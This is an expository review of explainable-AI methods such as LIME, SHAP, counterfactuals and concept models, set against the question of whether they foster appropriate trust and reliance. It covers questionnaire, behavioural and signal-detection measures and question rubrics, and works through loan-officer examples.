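# Do Explainable-AI Methods Support User Trust in Predictions?

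## Explanation methods and the claim that they build trust

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to show people why a machine-learning model gave a particular output, or how the model behaves in general. The most accurate models tend to be the hardest to understand. A person can read through a short decision tree, but a neural network or an ensemble of several hundred trees uses more arithmetic than anyone can follow. Explanation methods produce information meant to make such models easier to understand. Many papers on these methods also claim that the explanations will help people trust the model. Lipton (2016) was already questioning such claims in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, when the best-known methods were new.

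### What each kind of explanation shows

Suppose a bank runs loan applications through a classifier, a model that sorts each input into one of a few classes, here "will repay" and "will default". The applicant in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account, and the automated system turns her down. Her loan officer has to decide whether to accept the rejection, and the applicant wants to know what to do next. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind IBM's explanation toolkit, matches these different needs to different methods.

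A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. The officer might see a short list showing that the low balance raised the predicted risk a good deal, income raised it slightly, and a long time in one job lowered it. For a chest X-ray, the parts are regions of the image, and the scores form a heat map over the lungs. Grad-CAM computes such maps from gradients inside a neural network. It and its variants are the dominant methods for explaining predictions from radiographs, according to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025).

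A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In the standard illustration, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an applicant earning £30,000 a year learns that the loan would have been approved at £45,000. Acting on such an explanation may not lead to approval. A 32-year-old applicant who is told to raise her balance to $14,000 might increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34 with the money. Her age and income would then have changed as well as her balance, and there is no guarantee that a complex model would approve the new combination, or even every balance above $14,000. For X-rays, the counterfactual is another image. The method in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021) generates altered versions of the scan in which the features behind a prediction grow stronger or disappear.

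Other methods explain one case by pointing to others. The officer can look up past customers who resemble the applicant and see whether they repaid, as in the web demo that *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes. Data attribution instead lists the training examples that contributed most to the model's prediction, whether or not they resemble the applicant. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) does this with a technique from robust statistics that estimates how a prediction would change if one training example counted for slightly more. In the convention of *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that the model would be less confident in its prediction without that example.

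Concept-based explanations suit the X-ray better than the loan, because a loan officer already understands an input such as income, while a radiologist can't interpret a single pixel. A concept bottleneck model first predicts findings that a clinician would recognise, then derives the diagnosis from them. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, built one with eleven concepts. For a scan whose written report mentioned a hilar mass (a growth at the root of the lung), the model predicted "Suspicious Malignancy" and listed "Mass" and "Irregular Hilum/Mediastinum" as its reasons. An older model with the same concept detector made the same prediction but listed "Mass" and "Opacities", because it reports the two most probable concepts, whereas the newer model reports the two that contributed most to the diagnosis.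 A radiologist who saw only one list could not tell which rule had produced it.

A confidence score is the simplest thing the bank could show, a single number such as an 87% chance of default. It gives no reason for the prediction, but it is directly relevant to whether to accept it if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 87% of the applicants it scores at 87% do default. Calibration varies a lot between models. Rafferty and colleagues measured an average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency of 0.8 percentage points for their concept model and 3.8 for an ordinary image classifier.

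In the newest family of methods, a language model writes the explanation in prose. It may only translate scores that another method has computed, or it may have to work out by itself which factors drove another model's prediction. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) compared these two roles in credit risk and found that, without the scores, the language model's ranking of the factors generally agreed poorly with the reference ranking. Translating scores can also introduce errors. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave a small language model the four leading factors in a loan decision, and in one audited case it described three of them as raising the risk when their scores showed that they lowered it.

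One case from a small model is weak evidence about current systems. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested 20 language models, including the latest commercial ones, on a subtler fault in explanations of rule-based refusals, where the reason given is true but fixing it would not reverse the decision. For example, a family applying for public housing is correctly told that its assets exceed the limit. It reduces them and reapplies, but is refused again because it also owns a home. The commercial models mostly avoided this fault. In 92 to 99% of refusals with several grounds, changing the facts they cited could reverse the decision. Smaller open models did much worse.

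Language models can also explain their own output, but researchers disagree about how faithful these explanations are, meaning how accurately they describe what the model computes. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls them "questionably faithful". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they help predict what the model will do on other inputs, and that the best ones corrected roughly a third of wrong predictions. That experiment used other models, rather than people, to make the predictions.

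### How LIME and SHAP work

Pratama and Tseng note that two feature-attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, have become close to a default in credit risk. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME explains one prediction at a time, based on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave almost linearly near a single input.

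1. Perturb the input. Make some thousands of variants by changing parts of it at random: delete words from a text, grey out patches of an image, alter figures in a loan application.
2. Query the model. Run every variant through it and record the output. LIME needs no access to the model's insides.
3. Weight the variants by closeness. A variant at distance D from the original gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly distant variants stop counting.
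4. Fit a small linear model to the weighted results, with a cap on how many features it may use. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In the LIME paper's opening example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME gives "sneeze" and "headache" positive weights and "no fatigue" a negative one, and the doctor compares the list with what she knows about flu. The weights come from a linear fit to the model's output for cases similar to the patient's, and no linear fit describes the output well if it is strongly nonlinear even across those cases. LIME can also fail when the features it weights cannot represent what the model responds to. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the tint of the whole picture, which no set of patches can capture.

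*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and credits each one with the resulting change in the prediction. The credit depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. Suppose the average predicted risk is 20% and this applicant's is 60%. Revealing only her balance would move the estimate to 50%, and revealing only her income would move it to 25%. If her balance is revealed first, it gets 30 points and income gets 10. If her income is revealed first, it gets 5 points and the balance gets 35. The averages are 32.5 points for the balance and 7.5 for income, which add up to the 40-point difference between her predicted risk and the average.

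Lundberg and Lee proved that only this division satisfies three reasonable-looking conditions at once, and that LIME produces the same numbers with a particular choice of weights. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the scores also depend on how the analyst defines the model's output when a feature is "not yet revealed", which the theorem leaves open. Two competent analysts can therefore give the loan officer different lists. On Pratama and Tseng's credit model, LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them so differently that the correlation between the rankings, 0.43, was not statistically significant.

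### Where the trust claim comes from

Ribeiro and colleagues were concerned that people will not use a model they do not trust. They distinguished trusting a prediction, which means being willing to act on it, from trusting a model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably once in use. The loan officer has to decide whether to trust the prediction for each applicant, while the bank has to decide whether to trust the model enough to deploy it. Ribeiro and colleagues offered a LIME explanation to help people judge a single prediction. To help them judge the model, they offered a small set of explained cases, which an algorithm selects to cover the model's important features without repetition.

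"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, does not settle whether an explanation should raise or lower trust. In its flu example, a doctor uses the explanation to decide whether to trust the prediction, so a good explanation might lead her to reject it. In a later example, an image classifier mistakes an acoustic guitar for an electric one. LIME highlights the fretboard, and the paper claims that this "enhances trust in the classifier (even if the top predicted class is wrong)". A sensible mistake may be a good sign about the model as a whole, but that does not help someone who has to act on that one answer.

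Lipton raised the same issue that year. If trust is just confidence that a model performs well, then a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and the explanation "would serve no purpose". He also offered a more demanding definition, in which people care about which examples a model gets right as well as how many. Under this definition, people lose nothing by handing control to a model that errs only where humans also err, but a model that errs on cases humans find easy needs supervision, whatever its average accuracy.

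The US military's research agency, DARPA, wrote a version of that demand into its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. Its stated goal was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" matters because users also need to know when not to trust a system. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) lists questions a user should be able to answer, including "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" Eleven teams built explainable systems, a twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation. The plan was to compare people who used a system with its explanations to people who used it without them, measuring their trust, satisfaction, understanding of the system and task performance.

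The claim that explanations build "appropriate" trust spread faster than experiments testing it. Lundberg and Lee open by asserting that correct interpretation of a model's output "engenders appropriate user trust", but the user studies they report test whether explanations agree with human intuition. Arya and colleagues omit "appropriate" and call insight into a system's decision process a key component in fostering trust and confidence.

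### Three levels of testing

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers were judging explanations by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They sorted the possible ways to test explanations by how close each comes to real use.

An application-grounded test has real users do the real task with and without the explanations. For example, loan officers decide applications, or radiologists read scans. This is the most direct test, but it is slow and expensive because it takes experts' time. A human-grounded test simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. They might see an application and an explanation and guess what the model predicted, or say what the applicant would have to change to get a different answer. A functionally-grounded test involves no people, and the researcher scores the explanation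 with a formula, such as one that counts how few features it uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept such a score mainly where earlier work with people has shown that it tracks something people need, or where a method is too new for human trials.

The LIME paper shows how easily trust in a single prediction can be confused with trust in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues used a simulated user, not people, to test whether explanations help someone trust a single prediction. They randomly marked a quarter of the features as untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. The simulated user then judged each prediction from its explanation. LIME clearly outperformed the alternatives, but the simulated user knew exactly which features were untrustworthy and never misread an explanation, advantages a loan officer doesn't have. The paper's experiments with people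 concerned the model as a whole.

### More trust, or better-placed trust

Even a test with the right people on the right task can measure the wrong outcome, because the claim that explanations support trust can mean only that they make people trust the model more. Practitioners often want this, some of them to win over colleagues, according to the interviews in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020). Increased trust is also still a selling point in medicine. The abstract of *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) reports first that written reasoning increased radiologists' confidence, and then that it helped them check for errors. But trust can rise for no good reason. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) cites a study, with only 30 participants, that found little difference in trust between real and placebo explanations.

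The claim that explanations build trust can also mean that they help people trust the right predictions and doubt the wrong ones. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the example of a model that is right only half the time on a two-way choice, which is no better than chance. If an explanation lets users see which cases the model gets right, they have grounds to trust it in those cases, even though its accuracy has not changed.

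A numerical example shows how the two readings differ. Say the bank's model is right on 80 applications out of 100, and the officer, working without explanations, accepts 70 of its predictions, of which 56 are right and 14 wrong. With explanations, she accepts 90, of which 72 are right and 18 wrong. Her trust has gone up. She also makes more correct decisions, 74 instead of 62, but only because the model is usually right, and telling her to override it less often would have had the same effect. Suppose instead that with explanations she still accepts 70, but 66 of them are right and 4 wrong. She then makes 82 correct decisions, though a survey of how far she trusts the model might show no change.

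## Trust, reliance and how each is measured

A trust survey measures the loan officer's attitude, but accepting or overriding a prediction is behaviour. Research on automation separated the two more than a decade before LIME appeared. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. The agent can be a machine. An officer who could look up whether each applicant will repay would not need trust, and neither would one who lost nothing by a bad loan.

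### Attitude, property and behaviour

Many researchers prefer to define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which makes it an intention instead of an attitude. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman wrote this definition in 1995 for relations inside organisations. *Trust Us* links attitude and intention in a simple model, in which a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. A loan officer can think equally well of an AI system on every application and still be willing to follow it on a $500 loan but not on a $500,000 one.

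Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, describe trustworthiness as the property of a system that justifies trusting it. They add that people often trust models that lack this property, and that some people will not trust even the most trustworthy model. Methods such as LIME and SHAP do not change a model's accuracy. If an explanation raises a user's trust, it may bring that trust closer to the level the model warrants or push it past that level, and the size of the increase does not show which.

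Reliance is behaviour, so an experimenter can observe it directly. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the example of a bank adviser to show how reliance differs from trust. A customer may distrust the adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but conclude that this particular advice is wrong. People sometimes have little choice about using a system they distrust. In earlier experiments cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people accepted advice despite reservations about its source.

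Lee and See distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation that cannot do the job, from disuse, which is rejecting automation that can. Studies of AI advice usually call the corresponding errors over-reliance and under-reliance, as when an under-reliant officer overrides correct predictions.

### Questionnaires

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents two short questionnaires that later studies have reused. In the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, respondents rate eight statements about an explanation, such as whether it has enough detail or is useful to their goals, on five points from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The trust scale also has eight statements, which *Features of Explainability* (2022) reprints in a version for an app. They cover confidence, predictability, reliability,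 safety, speed, wariness, whether the app outperforms a novice, and whether the respondent likes using it to make decisions.

Someone who relies on the model appropriately can lose points on two of those statements, "I can count on it to be correct all the time" and "I am wary of the app". Suppose the officer knows that the model gets one application in five wrong and watches for those cases. She should disagree with the first statement and agree with the second, and both answers lower her trust score. The last statement on the satisfaction scale, that the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the system, comes closer to measuring appropriate reliance. But it records her opinion of her own judgement, and she could agree strongly while accepting every wrong prediction.

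Answers to such scales are fairly consistent. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used the satisfaction scale alongside a German version of the Trust in Automation Scale, which has separate items for trust and distrust. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer items meant to capture the same thing, was 0.73 for trust and 0.68 for distrust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who reported more trust in an AI system and more intention to rely on it followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was only 0.43, meaning self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Participants who used the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance, and those who used the AI's explanations tended to report more.

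Experimenters can also ask people to guess whether the model will be right, then compare the guesses with its actual accuracy. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which participants expected the system to be correct in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct in only 42.9%.

### Agreement, switching and the first answer

Behavioural measures are more varied than questionnaires. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, nearly all with novices. The most common measure was the accuracy of the final decisions, used in 16 experiments. Eight reported the agreement fraction, which is the share of all decisions in which the user's final answer matched the AI's. Eight reported the switch fraction, which is how often users who first disagreed with the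 AI changed to its answer. Neither fraction accounts for whether the AI was right, so a user who always adopts the AI's answer scores 100% on both, even when the AI is wrong.

Schemmer and colleagues centre their argument on another weakness of agreement as a measure. If the officer sees the application and the prediction together and agrees with the prediction, she may have followed the model or reached the same view on her own. Their solution, taken from research on human advice, is to have the user answer alone, see the advice, then answer again. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), for example, participants judged whether a review was genuine or deceptive, received the model's prediction, and judged the review again. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used such a sequential design and four showed the advice from the start,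 with some doing both.

The sequential design has a cost. A bank would normally put the prediction on the same screen as the application, and an officer who has just committed herself to an answer may cling to it more than she otherwise would. What the design gains is a record of who was right before the advice arrived. Schemmer and colleagues discard the cases where user and AI agree at the outset and build two measures from the rest:

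- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the user starts wrong, the AI is right and the user ends right ÷ all cases where the user starts wrong and the AI is right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the user starts right, the AI is wrong and the user ends right ÷ all cases where the user starts right and the AI is wrong.

Suppose the officer decides 100 applications alone and gets 70 right, while the model gets 80 right. They disagree on 30, of which the model is right on 20 and she is right on 10. When she sees the predictions, she switches to the model's answer on 12 of the 20, so her RAIR is 60%. She keeps her own answer on 6 of the 10, so her RSR is also 60%.

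Experiments need to report both RAIR and RSR, because a rise in RAIR can look like a clear improvement even when RSR falls. An officer who always deferred to the AI would have a perfect RAIR and an RSR of zero. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a milder case. Explanations that included examples raised RAIR by 0.3 to 32.9% compared with feature-based explanations (99% confidence interval), but lowered RSR by 1.0 to 24.6% compared with no explanation (95% confidence interval).

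### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis sort the experiments by how they define appropriate reliance. The traditional view, used in ten experiments, compares only the AI's prediction with the user's final answer. The appropriateness view, used in another ten, comes from Schemmer and colleagues. The dominance view, used in two, comes from work by Cabitza and colleagues on medical and other high-stakes decisions, where the worry is that users defer to the technology. This view classes each outcome by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. The table applies all three views to the officer's 100 applications.

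| Officer's first answer | Prediction | Final answer | Applications | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
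| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

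The over-reliance rate depends heavily on which view is used. In the traditional view, the officer accepts 14 of the 20 wrong predictions, a rate of 70%. Ten of those 14 are mistakes she would have made anyway. She abandoned a right answer for the model's wrong one in only 4 of the 10 cases where this was possible, a rate of 40%. Raees and Papangelis's appendix gives a third formula, which divides those 4 cases by all 30 initial disagreements, for a rate of 13%. Thirteen of the 22 experiments report a measure called over-reliance, and readers cannot compare the figures without checking the denominators. The traditional rate is the relevant one for judging whether an explanation exposes bad predictions, since a good explanation might also reveal an error that the officer shares. The 40% rate is relevant for judging whether the AI caused her to make mistakes.

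All of these measures treat reliance as a choice between accepting and overriding the AI's advice, but Lee and See already warned that it is often a matter of degree. When users give a number before and after seeing the AI's, an experimenter can calculate the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance to the AI's figure that the user moves. For example, a loan officer who puts the risk of default at 30%, sees the model's 60% and settles on 45% has given the advice a weight of one half.

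### Separating discrimination from readiness to accept

An explanation can lead users to accept more correct predictions by helping them recognise which predictions are correct, or by making them more willing to accept any prediction. Signal detection theory, originally used to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, can separate these two effects. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI advice by treating a correct prediction as the signal. This analysis requires four quantities.

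- Sensitivity, or the hit rate H = correct predictions accepted ÷ all correct predictions.
- Specificity = wrong predictions overridden ÷ all wrong predictions. The remainder, 1 − specificity, is the false-alarm rate F.
- Discrimination, d′ = z(H) − z(F).
- Response bias, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The idea is that each prediction seems more or less sound to the officer, and she accepts those above some threshold. Correct predictions tend to seem sounder to her than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. d′ is the distance between the centres of the groups, in standard deviations, and c is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c means she leans towards accepting.

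Whether the officer accepted 70 predictions or 90, she accepted correct and wrong ones at the same rate, so d′ was zero with and without explanations. When she accepted 70 and 66 of them were correct, she had accepted 82.5% of the correct predictions (H) and 20% of the wrong ones (F), which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

Real effects are usually mixed. For example, an explanation might raise acceptance of correct predictions from 70% to 85%, but also raise acceptance of wrong ones from 50% to 70%.

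| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 85% |
| Specificity | 50% | 30% |
| d′ | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| c | −0.26 | −0.78 |
| Right decisions to accept or reject, model right 80% of the time | 66% | 74% |
| Right decisions to accept or reject, model right 40% of the time | 58% | 52% |

Users' discrimination between right and wrong predictions has not changed, but they have become more willing to accept predictions. This helps only if the model is right more than about 57% of the time. With a model that is right 80% of the time, the share of right decisions rises from 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66% without the explanation to 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 30% = 74% with it. With a model that is right 40% of the time, the share falls by six points. A researcher who tested the explanation only with the better model and measured only decision accuracy would report that it works.

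Users in this example would do even better by ignoring the explanation. Accepting every prediction from the 80% model gives 80% correct decisions, and rejecting every prediction from the 40% model gives 60%. More generally, Schemmer and colleagues argue that if users could not detect any pattern in a model's errors, they should always follow a model that is better than they are and never follow one that is worse. Judging each prediction separately helps only when users can detect some difference between the wrong predictions and the correct ones.

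*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, found a similar pattern. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on how often participants followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice.

Subtracting F from H can give a different answer from d′. In the worked example the difference falls from 20 points to 15, even though d′ indicates that discrimination held steady. That conclusion assumes that both groups of predictions follow bell curves of equal width. Rates of 0 or 100%, which are common when a good model makes few errors, make z infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard correction, which is to add half a case to the count and one to the total. An officer who accepts none of four wrong predictions then gets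 an F of 0.5 ÷ 5, or 10%. With so few errors, the correction strongly affects the result, so a single short session is weak evidence of anyone's discrimination.

That paper also treats a wrong prediction as the signal, whereas Berger and colleagues treat a correct one as the signal. Switching between the two reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged. The paper also gives a formula for the best threshold, which depends on how common errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. The percentages in the worked example are based on equal harm from accepting a wrong prediction and overriding a correct one. If a default costs the bank ten times as much as losing a good customer, the officer should question an approval more readily than those percentages imply.

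H and F also depend on which cases are counted. Berger and colleagues count only those where the user first disagreed with the AI, so for a two-way choice H equals RAIR and F equals 1 − RSR. The officer with 100 applications has a d′ of 0.76 over all of them but 0.51 over the 30 disagreements. Part of her apparent skill at judging the model comes from her skill at judging loans, which leads her to agree with the model more often when it is right.

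Berger and colleagues estimated these rates across ten datasets in which people made decisions with AI advice, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, meaning that people were weak at telling good advice from bad and markedly reluctant to change their answers. The remedy differed by task. On deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and people were 51% accurate, so accepting more advice indiscriminately would have helped. On the sentiment of book reviews, people were 88% accurate and the AI was 84% accurate, so only much better discrimination could have made a large difference.

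### A study that measured only perceived trust

None of these calculations is possible for *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), a pre-registered experiment on explanations written by a language model. The researchers showed 128 people charts from established explanation methods, including SHAP, LIME and heat maps, in seven scenarios such as credit risk, heart attacks and defective circuit boards. Each participant saw all seven charts twice, once alone and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol that explained how to read the chart and what it meant. After each viewing, participants rated one statement about their understanding of the model and one about their trust in its prediction, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

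Average trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01, and understanding from 3.61 to 3.96. The estimated effect on trust was 0.26 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.33. The effect was similar among the 75 participants who passed every attention check, and trust rose by 0.30 in an earlier run with 63 other people and an older language model. This is solid evidence that people of this kind report somewhat more trust when a text accompanies the chart, which may matter to a company whose staff ignore its dashboards.

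The experiment cannot show whether the extra trust went to the right predictions. Participants never had to accept or override a prediction, and the analysis did not compare ratings of correct predictions with ratings of wrong ones. The average could have risen by a quarter of a point because trust rose for all predictions, or because it rose a lot for correct ones and fell for wrong ones. In three of the seven scenarios, the chart described the model's overall behaviour, so it is even less clear what participants were rating when they rated their trust in "the model's prediction". The baseline was a chart without text, so the experiment also cannot show how explanations affect trust compared with no explanation.

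It is also uncertain why trust rose. In the statistical analysis, nearly all of the increase was associated with greater understanding, but participants rated that understanding themselves. Truss and colleagues accept that the text may have given them a real grasp of the chart or only the "illusion" of one. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier research finding that users tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking them closely. At least one text also included a reason for trust that was unrelated to the prediction being explained. The researchers had instructed the language model to mention performance gains where it could, so participants read in the circuit-board text that heat maps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in the source study. For high-stakes uses, Truss and colleagues recommend comprehension checks, error-detection tasks and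 measures of behavioural reliance.

### Is trust a good yardstick?

Davis and colleagues would stop using trust to judge explanations, except in long-term studies of whole systems in real use. They trace the practice to the early 2000s, when builders of recommender systems used explanations to persuade a sceptical public to adopt their products. They call optimising an explanation for trust a kind of "metric hacking", because it can mislead users by raising their trust above the level that experience with the system would have produced. They would instead measure usefulness by randomly assigning people to do a task with or without the explanation. If both groups do equally well, the explanation has not helped. They expect trust to grow by itself as people use a system that serves them well.

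Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, raise a similar objection but keep the word "trust". Complete trust is appropriate only for a model that is always right, so an explanation can raise trust while lowering appropriate trust. They found no accepted threshold for appropriate trust in the fifteen surveys they examined. Researchers can therefore compare methods but have no agreed standard for judging whether any of them does well enough.

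A model helps nobody if people refuse to use it. Visser and colleagues cite two experiments from the 1990s on operators of automated systems. In one, by Muir and Moray, people used the automation they trusted and did not use the rest. In the other, by Lee and Moray, operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. In Berger and colleagues' data, people followed 34% of the correct advice, which suggests that the problem persists. However, their analysis measured behaviour, so it does not show how much of the reluctance was due to distrust.

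This is a good reason to care about trust, particularly where the model is much better than its users, but a weaker reason to judge explanations by how much trust they produce. If the aim is to get people to accept more predictions from a good model, researchers can count acceptances directly. They should also check whether telling users the model's accuracy works as well as explaining its predictions. A trust score might still help to explain why people don't accept predictions, which researchers can't learn from acceptance rates alone.

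Lowering everyone's trust would reduce over-reliance, but users would also override more correct predictions. Visser and colleagues argue that users need to be able to find reasons against relying on a system in a particular case. They propose measuring distrust separately from trust, since a person can value a system and still watch it closely, but concede that few researchers have tested this two-dimensional view. The trust and distrust items in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* had a correlation of −0.6, so the two clearly overlap, but not enough for one score to replace the other.

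## The questions a rubric asks about predictions, models and data

Many studies assume that explanations increase trust. Visser and colleagues, following Kästner and colleagues, call this the "explainability-trust hypothesis". Experiments on it have had mixed results. Kästner and colleagues discuss one possible reason, which is that explanations can also expose wrong predictions, and trust should then fall. That is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis almost impossible to refute. If a loan officer trusts the model less after seeing explanations, they may still have worked by showing her its faults.

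To test the claim, researchers have to replace the question "Does the explanation help the officer trust the model?" with questions that have right answers, such as "Will this applicant repay?" and "Would the model have approved her with $10,000 more in her account?" An experimenter can ask officers both questions, with and without the explanation, and count the right answers. A rubric is a fixed list of such questions. Because the list is fixed, a researcher can't wait for the results and then pick the question on which a favourite method did best.

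A rubric needs separate questions because a method can help with one and be useless for another. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) tested whether six methods enabled users to judge, trust and question AI decisions, and no method performed best on all three.

### Published sets of questions

One set of questions comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ward's *Interpretability evaluation* lists the three behind that paper's simulated experiments. Are the explanations faithful to the model? Can they help users decide whether to trust a prediction? Are they useful for evaluating the model as a whole? The paper's experiments with people tested whether users could choose which of two classifiers generalises better, improve a model by selecting its features, and describe irregularities in a classifier's behaviour.

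An experimenter can check the answers to all of these questions, but the answer about trusting a prediction doesn't tell a loan officer whether an applicant will repay. In the simulation that Ribeiro and colleagues ran, a prediction counted as trustworthy if it did not depend on features they had marked as untrustworthy. Suppose the applicant's postcode is such a feature. If the model would refuse her with or without it, the refusal is trustworthy in this sense, even if she would have repaid the loan in full. Ribeiro and colleagues scored each explanation method with F1, which penalises a simulated user both for trusting untrustworthy predictions and for doubting trustworthy ones. F1 is a good measure of how well users tell two groups apart, but here the groups were predictions that did and did not depend on the marked features, regardless of whether the predictions were correct.

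Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, produced the most widely used set, the XAI Question Bank. They reviewed existing explanation methods, worked out which questions each could answer, and took the list to 20 designers and user-experience practitioners at IBM, who said which questions came up among their own users. The bank has nine categories. Three cover the training data, the system's output and its performance, and a fourth, "How", covers the model's overall logic. The rest concern a single case:

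- Why did it get this prediction?
- Why not a different one?
- What if the input changed?
- How to be that: what change would produce a different prediction?
- How to still be this: what changes would leave the prediction the same?

Liao and colleagues matched methods to questions as follows.

| Explanation | Questions it can address |
|---|---|
| Weights of features across the whole model | How |
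| Decision tree or rules that approximate the whole model | How, Why, Why not, What if |
| Feature attribution for one prediction | Why |
| Rules that guarantee this prediction | Why, How to still be this |
| Chart of how the prediction changes with a feature | What if, How to be that, How to still be this |
| Features whose change would alter the prediction | Why, Why not, How to be that |
| Similar example with the same outcome | Why, How to still be this |
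| Similar example with a different outcome | Why, Why not, How to be that |

LIME and SHAP fall under feature attribution, so they address only "Why". One practitioner working on a tool for managing sales inventory found this frustrating, since LIME could indicate that a garment would not sell because it was boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would have sold. The table matches no method to questions about training data, output or performance. Liao and colleagues expected descriptive information to answer those. They based the matches on the research literature and had four other experts review them, but did not test whether users could answer the questions with the help of an explanation.

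The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. Some of the others were about how the system changes over time or other people's experience with it. Practitioners often ranked "Why" questions at the top and repeatedly ranked performance questions at the bottom. They worried that lay users would struggle to interpret an accuracy figure, and that accuracy on test data might not match what users experienced.

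End users may see this differently. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for non-experts, asked people what would help them calibrate their trust in AI on tasks such as pricing houses and identifying birds. Most wanted to know the AI's accuracy. The studies covered different products, but it probably matters more that Liao and colleagues learned about users from the people who design for them. Some participants in EUCA also took a large training dataset as a reason for trust, though a large dataset may still contain nobody like the applicant the officer is assessing. So a rubric needs questions that users should ask but often don't, as well as the ones they do ask.

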